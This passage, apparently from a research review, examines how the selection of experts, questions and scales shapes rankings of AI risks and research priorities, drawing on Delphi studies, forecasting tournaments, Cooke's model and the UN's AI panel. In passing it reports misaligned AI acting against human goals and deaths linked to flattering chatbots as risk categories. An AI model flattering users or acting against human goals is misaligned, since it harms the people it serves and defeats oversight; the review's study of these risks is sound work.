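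It made no clear difference either whether the researchers recruited participants through professional networks, a conference or an advertisement. This is mildly reassuring about guest lists, but only seven people came through the advertisement. The questions were also about measurable facts, and people from different networks could be equally good at forecasting turtle strandings but disagree about whether turtles matter more than coral.

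### How well Cooke's weights work

In most studies that use Cooke's model, nobody observes the quantities the experts estimated. Researchers therefore test the model on the calibration questions. They use some to set the weights and then check the combined estimate on the others.

Cooke and colleagues used 80% of the questions to set the weights and found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. Colson and Cooke had earlier examined 33 of these studies and found an advantage in 26. The measure was calibration multiplied by information, as in the model itself. On calibration alone, the performance-weighted estimates were somewhat worse, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Their advantage came from narrower ranges. A funder who mainly wants to avoid bad surprises might reasonably prefer equal weights.

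Colson and Cooke also cite Eggstaff and colleagues' analysis of older data, in which the weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted median in 74% of test predictions.

Other researchers had mixed results. Robert Clemen found that weighting performed better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but not when they expanded the sample to 40. All three removed one calibration question at a time and had the model predict it. Cooke argues that this is biased against weighting, because an expert who did badly on the removed question gets too much weight in the prediction. His objection is fair, but he invented the model and helped write both of the more favourable analyses.

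The evidence that experts differ in skill is stronger. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times to see how much scores would vary by luck alone. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Chance would produce only two or three such studies. Most experts did poorly in absolute terms. Only 133 of 516 (about 26%) had a calibration score above 0.05, so an expert's confidence is a poor guide to how far to trust the estimate.

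### When the panel is one-sided

Anonymity hides who holds a view but doesn't change how many people on the panel hold it. In *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity*, Kepp, Aavitsland and colleagues (2024) argue that a Delphi consensus can mislead for this reason even if the organisers run every round properly. Kepp developed the idea with John Ioannidis, a critic of research methods.

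Their example is *A multinational Delphi consensus to end the COVID-19 public health threat*, a study with 386 panellists from 112 countries and territories. Four co-chairs chose a core group of 40 people, who then named other experts. Average agreement with the statements rose from 89% in the first round to 96% in the third, so most of the agreement existed before the panellists saw each other's answers. The selection process may have favoured people who already agreed, or the statements may have been sensible.

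Kepp and colleagues found that at least 35% of the core group (at least 14 people) had campaigned for Zero-COVID, a policy of eliminating the virus. With rare exceptions, the published consensus did not disclose this. The core group's views mattered more than its size suggests, because its members helped choose the rest of the panel and people tend to know others who agree with them.

This evidence shows who was on the panel, but not that a different panel would have reached different conclusions. It also doesn't show how common support for elimination was among COVID-19 experts overall. If about a third of them supported it, a core group with the same share would be representative, not stacked. The failure to disclose the campaigning is easier to criticise, because readers could not judge how much the campaigning mattered.

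Critics responded in blogs. Respectful Insolence's *John Ioannidis attacks The BMJ as biased about COVID-19 in a preprint* (2024) disputes that the panellists' positions, such as the claim that the virus spreads through the air, were radical. Science-Based Medicine describes the dispute as one between supporters of natural herd immunity and the Delphi panel. Neither point answers the complaint about disclosure, but both expose a weakness in the charge of stacking. Anyone making that charge needs some idea of a balanced panel, and their own opinions may influence it.

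The Delphi's critics had also selected themselves. Kepp and colleagues limited authorship to highly cited scientists who had published on COVID-19. At least three of the 66 authors had signed the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 statement that opposed lockdowns and favoured protecting mainly the most vulnerable. They disclosed this and wanted the Delphi's panellists to make similar disclosures.

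Older advice on reporting consensus studies did little to prevent one-sided panels. *Existing guidance on reporting of consensus methodology* (van Zuuren, Logullo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 18 publications that gave such advice. Sixteen covered panel composition, but only four dealt with conflicts of interest or funding, and none covered the role of the chairs or steering committee. The newer *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* recommends disclosing the financial and non-financial conflicts of both panellists and organisers and explaining how the organisers dealt with them, which helps readers detect a one-sided panel but doesn't make it more balanced.

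Weighting experts by performance would only partly correct a skewed panel. If the campaigners on a panel were overconfident, Cooke's model would reduce their influence. But Soares and colleagues warn that the weights may favour experts who are well informed but biased. An expert could give excellent answers to ten questions about past infection rates and still have a strong interest in one policy. The model also can't give weight to people the organisers never invited.

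### Why nobody can fully score a research priority

Scoring rules can only be applied to judgements that can be checked against outcomes. As Hemming and colleagues explain, structured protocols restrict experts to facts that they can express as numbers or probabilities. Experts can estimate how many models thieves will steal by 2030, but whether to study model theft before job losses also depends on values. Two panellists might agree that a programme on cyberattacks would save 100 lives and that an equally expensive programme on automation would keep 20,000 people in work. If they disagree about which to fund, no future event will prove either of them wrong.

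Even the factual part of a priority is hard to score, because it includes what would happen without the research. If a funder pays for work on cyberattacks and the attacks then decline, nobody can observe whether they would have declined anyway. A useful warning can also score badly. Someone who gives a 60% chance of a serious attack gets a poor Brier score of 0.36 if companies listen to her and prevent it.

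Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to check. Suppose each of many unrelated accidents has a 1% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. Each time an accident doesn't happen, the second forecaster gets a slightly better score, despite being wrong by a factor of ten. Her average score will eventually be worse, by 0.009² = 0.000081 per question, but it would take about 2,000 questions to distinguish that difference clearly from chance. For a disaster that could happen only once, the scores would be almost no help in determining who had been right.

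Soares and colleagues, writing about healthcare, suggest that consensus methods may be less suitable for deciding what further research to commission, because they can hide how much experts differ. Strong disagreement may be a sign that a question needs more study. Organisers can deal with part of the problem by collecting forecasts and value judgements separately. They would then score the near-term forecasts, and readers could see whether the panellists disagreed about the facts or about what mattered.

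### The methods against four needs

A list of AI research priorities should depend as little as possible on the participants' status and on who received an invitation. It should also allow for risks the organisers did not list and preserve disagreement. No study appears to have compared all the methods on these four criteria, so the ratings in the table are judgements based on how each method works.

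Most structured methods are weakest in how they choose whom to invite. Soares and colleagues compared five protocols, including Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model, and found few details in any of them about how to recruit experts. Forecasting tournaments do better if anyone can enter, but they depend heavily on which questions the organisers ask. Nominal groups make it easier to raise new risks, but only those that a participant already knows about.

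| Method | Independence from status | Independence from invitation | Openness to unlisted risks | Record of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | Low | Low | Medium: anyone can raise a risk, but quiet people may not | Low, unless someone takes detailed notes |
| Nominal group technique | Medium: private estimates, but an open discussion | Low | High, if members begin by writing down their own ideas | High, if the organisers publish the private ratings |
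| Delphi method | High | Low: a large panel can still be one-sided | Medium: high only if the first round invites new items | High, if the organisers publish the spread of answers and the reasons |
| IDEA protocol | Medium to high | Low | Low: the organisers write the questions | High, if they publish the individual estimates |
| Cooke's model | High: test results replace reputation | Low to medium: it can reduce an invitee's influence but cannot add anyone | Low: the organisers write the questions | Medium: dissenting estimates remain on file but may get no weight |
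| Forecasting tournament | High | High, if anyone can enter | Low, unless entrants can propose questions | High: every forecast has a date and a number |
| Adversarial collaboration | Medium | Low: somebody chooses the opponents | Low: it starts from a known dispute | High: the opponents publish what they still dispute |

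## What surveys and structured rankings of AI risks found

Researchers have applied several of these methods to AI, and their rankings differ. The choice of experts may explain some of the difference, but the studies also asked different questions, offered different lists of risks and measured harm differently. Any of these can change a ranking even if the experts stay the same.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

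The largest of these rankings is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts by Alexander Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They also published a self-nomination form and approached others through professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 of the 272 experts (40%) presumably came through the form and the networks.

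Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. These are reasonable tests of expertise, but they would have excluded someone who knows about AI only because a program wrongly refused her a loan.

The 24 risks came from the AI Risk Repository, a collection of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Peter Slattery, one of the study's five core researchers, had helped sort the collection. The repository is broad, but it contains only risks that earlier frameworks had listed, and the study's procedure had no step for adding new ones.

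The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all of them. Experts rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations carried on as before, then assuming they took cost-effective precautions. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity in the first scenario.

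| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

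The order of these five risks means little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth and all the intervals overlap. The top five also depend on the measure used. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, which acts against human goals or values, at about 17%, higher than their figure for false information. But misaligned AI is not in the table because its average severity was lower. A funder who cared mainly about the worst outcomes could draw up a different list from the same answers.

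The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Adding these figures together would be misleading because an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and one disaster could make another more likely.

### Why concern and severity differed

Saeri and colleagues also asked the whole panel to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Cyberattacks and weapons came first with 26.8%, so nearly three-quarters of the respondents left out the most popular choice. Next came centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%), and the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If everyone had made three choices at random, each risk would have received

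3 / 24 = 12.5%.

The leading risks were therefore clearly more popular than average, but none came close to a majority.

The two rankings differed most visibly on overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and unsafe use in medical emergencies. It ranked eighth as a concern but 20th by severity. Only the 111 experts who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity, while anyone could name it as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more striking, or that their concerns included something the severity scale did not measure.

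The scale offers some support for the second explanation. It covered ten kinds of harm, including injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy, but had no category for loneliness or emotional dependence. The study's data are public, so another researcher could count the top concerns of the 111 people who claimed expertise in overreliance. If overreliance still came eighth among them, the difference between the two groups would not explain the gap.

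### What counted as a catastrophe

The scale set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses or, for example, the global collapse of democracy. At these thresholds, one death corresponds to

100 billion / 1 million = 100,000 dollars.

Few people would defend that exchange rate, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after tests with six experts because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. This left a gap in the scale. The level below ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither level.

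One expert noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, their lost pay would reach the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe, even if AI made society as a whole much richer. In other comments, experts treated fraud losses of $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably because they add up to $100 billion over five years. Someone who thought the threshold applied to a single event would have rated the same fraud much lower.

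The scale worked worst for AI welfare, the possibility that people might mistreat AI systems capable of suffering. None of the ten kinds of harm applied to AI systems, so the researchers told experts to adapt the category for human and civil rights. Many found this hard. One wrote that the risk was almost certainly "nothing", but that in the unlikely case that AI systems could suffer, the harm might be many times that of factory farming. That view is hard to express on a scale that defines its levels by human deaths and dollars.

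Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts and warned that its low ratings do not mean experts thought it unimportant. They add that the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason. A meeting could include every specialist in either subject and still produce a useless answer.

### Self-selection, consensus and discussion

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses in their sample. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. Experts who rate only their own subjects may overrate them, as doctors tend to overrate their own procedures. Of the experts whose region is known, 79% worked in Europe or North America.

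They applied a consensus threshold only to questions about who was vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. At least 90% of the ratings had to lie within one point of the median, and a minimum share had to fall exactly on it. That share is given as more than 60% in the main text but more than 50% in the supplement. Agreement was strongest at the extremes. The experts reached consensus 81% of the time when the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable".

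The panel considered users and the public most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. In the medical studies, people were more critical of performance criteria they would have to meet themselves, so a panel with more than nine people from frontier AI companies might have assigned responsibility differently.

It is unclear how much the experts influenced each other, because the paper and its supplement don't give the ratings for each round. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's ratings, the full comments and an AI-written summary of them. Some changed their minds, including one who raised their rating of schools' vulnerability from minimal to high after reading the other comments. Others explained why they still disagreed with the majority. If the first and last rankings were nearly the same, the result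 would mostly reflect who took part, as seems to have been the case in the COVID-19 Delphi.

### Rankings of security projects and research topics

Two other groups of researchers ranked possible remedies instead of risks. Gekker and colleagues held a workshop on AI security with 14 participants, whom they invited through professional networks and individual outreach. The project ranked as most important was a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, followed by sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies and setting rules for what AI agents may access.

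They also produced a second ranking, by cost-effectiveness:

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing projects + 1)).

The 14 workshop participants supplied only the importance scores. Seven other experts estimated the effort, and two researchers counted existing projects. Among the 20 projects for which the paper gives full figures, importance varies by a factor of about five, while the formula's denominator varies by a factor of several hundred. The seven experts and two researchers therefore had far more influence on the second ranking than the workshop participants did.

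A different option, an online collection of security resources, came first for cost-effectiveness, although its importance score was 8.75, compared with 46.89 for the deterrence strategy. Protocols for auditing AI companies came second, and specifications for red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, came third. Both the protocols and the specifications are close to services sold by Irregular, the company that helped design the study.

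This does not prove bias, because cheap projects that few others are working on should do well on such a measure. RAND's independent reviewers knew about the company's commercial interest, but the paper does not report their conclusions, so readers have to trust that the review would have caught a problem.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranked 105 topics in technical research. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 (about 10%) rated at least one topic. They scored topics from 1 to 5 on whether solving the main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and on whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The survey team multiplied each topic's two average scores to measure how promising it was.

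The list of topics partly determined who was on the panel. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers whose papers they had used to illustrate the topics, so people working on a subject missing from the list were less likely to be invited. The organisers did seek advice on the list from about 15 experts beforehand, and respondents could name missing topics in their comments.

The bigger problem was the number of answers. The 53 respondents made 546 assessments altogether, so the average topic received only

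546 / 105 = 5.2

assessments. The researchers dropped 29 topics for which they had too few. The winner was research on predicting which new abilities will emerge as AI models grow, with a perfect 5 for importance from three people and 4.25 for tractability from four. If one of the three had given it a 4, its score would have fallen from 21.25 to about 19.8 and it would have come third.

The ranking's broad pattern is more reliable than its exact order. Nine of the top 15 topics involved evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, and some of these had 14 or more ratings. The organisers had asked respondents to rate subjects they knew well, which makes it less striking that 52 of the 53 found at least one topic both important and tractable.

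The panel's background may also have favoured this kind of work. Of those who gave their main field, 84% named machine learning, computer science or engineering. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them recruited through one conference. Technical researchers tended to value research with human subjects less than others did, and they collaborated less across disciplines. A technical panel asked how chatbots affect lonely users may therefore recommend testing the chatbot, where a mixed panel would recommend interviewing the users. O'Brien and colleagues' survey can't show whether this happened, because they deliberately left social questions off the list.

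### Specialists against forecasters

The best evidence on how the choice of participants affects risk estimates comes from a tournament in which two groups answered the same questions at the same time. From June to October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other causes. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers' summary, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a lesser catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%.

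The groups differed most about AI. The median specialist in the tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth of that. A funder that supports research on any technology with at least a 1% chance of causing extinction this century would include AI based on the specialists' estimate but not the superforecasters'.

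Discussion did little to close this gap. The organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. Longer discussion would not have made the result much less dependent on who was invited.

The gap doesn't show which group was right. Specialists may know more about AI, but people who consider extinction unlikely have less reason to specialise in it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the groups on 38 shorter-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found them about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters made at least one large mistake about AI, giving only a 2.3% chance that it would reach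 gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This mistake about the pace of progress should make them less confident about the risks, but it doesn't show that 3% is the right figure for extinction.

Probabilities this small are also hard to elicit, a problem Karger discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. People seldom need to distinguish a chance of one in 30 from one in 300 in everyday life, but the disagreement about AI is roughly that large.

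Some of the same researchers then tried adversarial collaboration, described in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Again, neither side moved far towards the other. Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration as a way to resolve disagreements that remained after their Delphi study, but this result gives little reason for optimism. However, the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and participants with milder views might have been easier to persuade.

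### Newer panels and a meeting of leaders

Asking the same people a question repeatedly makes it easier to tell whether a different result reflects a change of opinion or a change in who was invited. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey meant to follow more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public for three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's new answers to a question it first answered in the summer of 2025.

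The panel's organisers still decide what to ask. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that they devoted the fourth round to AI research and development because some experts believe AI systems could improve their successors and set off an explosion of new capabilities. The panel's answers can show how likely its members think this is, but not whether they would have chosen the subject over, say, the effect of chatbots on children.

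Surveys of people invited to AI safety meetings are rarer. One took place in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in research on AI safety and human extinction. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median estimate of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would match human abilities in general by 2033.

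These estimates are far higher than those in the 2022 tournament, but the guest list is only one possible reason. The summit survey asked about permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and AI advanced a great deal in the three and a half years between the tournament and the survey. Critics also pointed out that people who doubt that AI is dangerous rarely become leaders in AI safety. One objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views, and had then put memos on the reading list that promoted a particular priority, preventing takeovers by people using AI. If attendees read the memos before answering the survey, a shared priority could have come from the guest list, the reading or both.

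### The rankings side by side

The table compares the three top-ranked items in each study.

| Ranking | Who answered | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, severity | Experts in each risk | Dangerous capabilities | Competition | Cyberattacks and weapons |
| Delphi study, top concerns | The whole panel | Cyberattacks and weapons | Centralisation of power | Disinformation and influence |
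| Gekker and colleagues, importance | 14 workshop participants | National deterrence strategy | Intelligence sharing with AI companies | Rules for AI agents' access |
| Gekker and colleagues, cost-effectiveness | The same 14, seven other experts and two researchers | Collection of security resources | Auditing protocols | Red-teaming specifications |
| O'Brien and colleagues, promise | 53 researchers, about five per topic | Predicting new abilities | Tests for help with weapons of mass destruction | Tests for deception and persuasion |

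The workshop and the Delphi study produced very different rankings, but the two are compatible because the Delphi panel ranked dangers and the workshop ranked projects within one field. Someone could consider the centralisation of power a grave danger and still think that sharing intelligence is the best way to protect AI companies from theft.

The rankings agree more where their subjects overlap. Weapons and dangerous capabilities rated highly in the Delphi study, and tests for both rated highly in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. Confidential computing, which protects data and AI models while a computer is using them, ranked fourth for importance at the workshop but had the lowest cost-effectiveness score of the 20 projects with full figures. In the survey, it scored 4.57 for importance but 3.43 for tractability. Two groups recruited in different ways both considered it valuable but difficult,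 although the evidence is thin, with seven ratings in the survey and 14 participants at the workshop.

### How the question and the list change the answer

The Delphi study's second scenario is good evidence that the question experts are asked affects how they rank risks, because the same experts rated the same risks on the same scale in both scenarios. When they assumed cost-effective precautions, the estimated chance of a catastrophe from competition fell from about 17% to 7%, while for centralisation of power it fell only from 18% to 11%. Environmental harm and inequality were among the five risks that stayed above 10%, though neither was in the top five for severity. A funder may therefore get a different list by asking which risks will remain dangerous after such precautions than by asking which are dangerous now.

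Agreement also depends on whether experts have to choose between items. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about safety practices, and found overwhelming support for many of them, including outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. These experts could support every practice, whereas the Delphi panel's members could choose only three concerns each, and their choices varied widely. An organiser who wants to announce a consensus can ask about each item separately, but a funder with a limited budget learns more when experts have to choose.

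The way a list divides a subject can also decide the winner. The Delphi study treated disinformation campaigns and the loss of a shared reality as separate risks, but combined cyberattacks with all kinds of weapons. If the first two had been a single item, the share of respondents choosing it would have been

22.1% + 21.6% − the share who chose both.

The combined share exceeds the 26.8% for cyberattacks and weapons unless at least 16.9% of respondents chose both of the items being combined, which would be more than three-quarters of those who chose the loss of a shared reality. A combined item might therefore well have come first. The comparison is not exact, because anyone who chose both items would have had an extra choice and might have used it for cyberattacks and weapons.

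A survey can't rank topics it leaves out. O'Brien and colleagues omitted governance to keep their survey manageable, so its absence from the top 15 is not evidence of how important it is. In the Delphi study, by contrast, 155 of 272 experts claimed expertise in failures of governance. The earlier *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* noted that most such scenarios had received little scrutiny and recommended searching for others, which would be missing from a list copied from the existing literature.

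### How the scale changes the answer

Scales can reward disagreement. Suppose all participants at the security workshop had given one project a 4 for importance, while half had given another a 5 and half a 3. Both would average 4 on the original scale. After Gekker and colleagues converted the scores, the first project would have 10 points and the second

(100 + 1) / 2 = 50.5.

The deterrence strategy, which ranked first, divided opinion more than most projects. The standard deviation of its original scores was 1.12, compared with an average of 0.89 for all 68 projects. The organisers may have wanted this, since a 5 was meant to signal a far more valuable project than a 4, but readers could easily mistake the winner for the project with the widest support.

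The definition of a catastrophe makes an even larger difference. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi study's one million, and it had no alternative threshold of $100 billion. Estimates for 2030 from forecasting tournaments range from 0.01% to 0.35%, whereas the Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by then. The gap mostly reflects these different definitions, not a disagreement between forecasters and AI experts.

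The studies also summarised their answers differently. The tournament's headline figures are medians, while the Delphi study's are means, which a few very worried people can raise. If 90 experts say 1% and ten say 60%, the median is 1% but the mean is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60 = 6.9%.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the survey of AI safety leaders, where the mean was 34% and the median 25%. Inviting a few people with extreme views can therefore affect the results more when the organiser reports means than medians.

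### What remains for the choice of people

In the tournament, specialists and generalists answered the same question on the same scale, so the eightfold gap between their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI is the clearest sign that the choice of people matters. But the organisers of most closed meetings choose among specialists. The gap between two groups of specialists, such as company engineers and academic critics of the industry, could be larger or smaller, and it could concern different risks.

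The Delphi study's public data might help a little. Its 102 panellists from universities and 54 from other research organisations are enough for a rough comparison of the two groups' top concerns, but the nine from frontier AI companies are too few for that. If four of the nine had named weapons as a top concern, the true share among similar employees could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 80%.

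## Ways of choosing people and questions that reduce dependence on one guest list

An organiser who invites one group and publishes its list of risks can't tell how different another group's list would have been. The most direct way to find out is to put the same question to several separately chosen groups, called parallel panels. Other reforms change who can join a panel or who proposes the questions. Most of the evidence on these reforms comes from medicine, but a few organisations have tried some of them on AI.

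### Testing a list with parallel panels

In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) ran three nine-member panels on hysterectomy and three on operations that restore blood flow to the heart. Specialist medical societies nominated experts, and the researchers drew names at random within categories so that the panels had a similar mix. The panels for each treatment worked separately and rated the same patient descriptions from 1 to 9. The researchers then checked how often those panels reached the same verdict.

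| Verdict | Agreement between panels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Heart operation inappropriate or not | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Heart operation necessary or not | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate or not | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For inappropriate heart operations, a kappa of 0.52 with 95% agreement implies that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement. Chance agreement is this high when panels call very few cases inappropriate, because they then agree on most cases whatever they think of the difficult ones.

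The difficult cases mattered in practice, because when the researchers applied each panel's verdicts to real patients, the share of operations that counted as inappropriate varied by 100%. Presumably, that share was twice as high under one panel's standards as under another's. The share that counted as necessary varied by only 20%. Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the ratings could help compare groups of patients but should not decide an individual patient's treatment. In a later review, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*, Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012), including Shekelle, were more positive about using the method to study overuse and underuse of surgery.

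Agreement on a long list can also look more useful than it is. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels*, the panels rated 2,894 patient descriptions, but the researchers needed only 259 of them to classify 1,020 real cases. Panels could agree on thousands of descriptions that rarely apply and still disagree on the common ones. For AI risks, comparing each panel's ten top-ranked risks would therefore make more sense than comparing their ratings of every risk.

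The heart and hysterectomy panels each came from a single pool of nominees, so the test measured the luck of the draw but not the influence of whoever made the nominations. An AI version would need at least two pools. AI companies and computer science departments could nominate people for one, and unions, consumer groups and public health bodies for the other. The organisers would draw several panels at random from each pool, give them all the same briefing and ask each to choose ten risks from the same list of 40. Two panels choosing at random would share on average

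10 × 10 / 40 = 2.5

risks. Suppose that panels from the same pool share seven risks on average, and panels from different pools share four. The list would then depend on who made the nominations. If both averages were four, it would depend mostly on chance, and larger panels would help more than new nominators. If both were nine, the choice between these two pools would hardly matter.

Three panels from each pool would give weak evidence. Six panels can be divided into two sets of three in ten ways, so even if the pools made no difference, the division by pool would show the largest gap about one time in ten. With four panels from each pool, there are 35 possible divisions, and the chance falls to about 3%. Eight panels of nine people would need 72 participants, fewer than took part in either edition of the Singapore Consensus.

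The panels should also write down the risks they think of before they see the common list. In the study of stroke patients and clinicians, the groups' ideas differed a lot, and a test that started with 40 fixed risks would miss such differences.

### Open applications and the UN panel

The UN General Assembly tried recruiting more openly when it set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 unpaid members, who assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* listed the criteria in advance: expertise in AI or a related field, a mix of disciplines, and balance by region and gender. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation.

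The call for applications ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applicants from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. He then recommended a single list of 40 names, so about 1.5% of applicants got a place.

The General Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against the list, and the United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it objected to Russia's nominee. Governments voted on the list as a whole, so they couldn't reject one person and keep the rest.

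The open call widened the pool of candidates, but a few officials still made the final choice. They chose an unusual mix of members. Eight of the 40 come from African countries, compared with two of the 211 experts whose region is known in the 272-person Delphi study. The comparison is rough, because the UN lists nationality while the Delphi study recorded where people worked.

Opening the panel's membership to applicants did not widen its scope, because its mandate had already limited it to non-military uses of AI. An expert on autonomous weapons could have won a seat, but the panel's reports still could not have covered those weapons.

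The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, covers seven areas, including child safety, culture, human rights and security. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report does not establish its independence* that the report emphasises the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which some of the panel's most prominent members study. They argued that readers can't tell whether this emphasis reflects a considered judgement or the panel's composition, because the panel did not explain how it chose and ranked topics.

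The complaint about method is stronger than the complaint about emphasis, because the executive summary covers AI-generated sexual abuse material and deaths linked to flattering chatbots before catastrophe. But the report's attention to children could also reflect its membership. One member, Sonia Livingstone, studies children's use of technology, and the report cites two of her papers. A broader panel may list more kinds of risk simply because each member brings a subject.

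The panel also had to invent its own procedures. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, notes that the panel's founding resolution did not say how to set them. At the February vote, Britain urged the members to agree on how to manage differences of opinion and to publish what they decided. In its preliminary report, the panel claims only "a broad consensus among its members" and gives no threshold for consensus.

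Members have to disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the report or the documents on the panel's organisation. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, by the journalist Ahmed (2026), reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such links do not prove that anybody changed the text, but they show why an open call does not remove the need to publish members' interests.

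### Letting patients set the questions

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative founded in 2003, opens up the questions as well as the panel. It helps patients, carers and clinicians agree on the ten most important research questions about a subject, usually a health condition. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, and Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, describe the main steps:

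1. A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians runs a survey that asks, in an open question, what people would like research to answer.
2. Specialists combine similar questions and remove those that research has already answered.
3. Patients, carers and clinicians vote in a second survey, which leaves 20 to 30 questions.
4. At a workshop, small groups discuss and rank these questions. The organisers change the groups' membership at least once and combine the rankings, and the whole workshop then agrees on ten.

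Organisations with a commercial interest in the topic may not fund the process.

Crowe and colleagues compared the priorities of the first 14 partnerships with random samples of clinical trials that recruited in Britain over roughly the same period. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments in the partnerships' priorities, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% in commercial trials. Education, psychological therapy, exercise and similar treatments made up 59% in the priorities and less than 3% in commercial trials.

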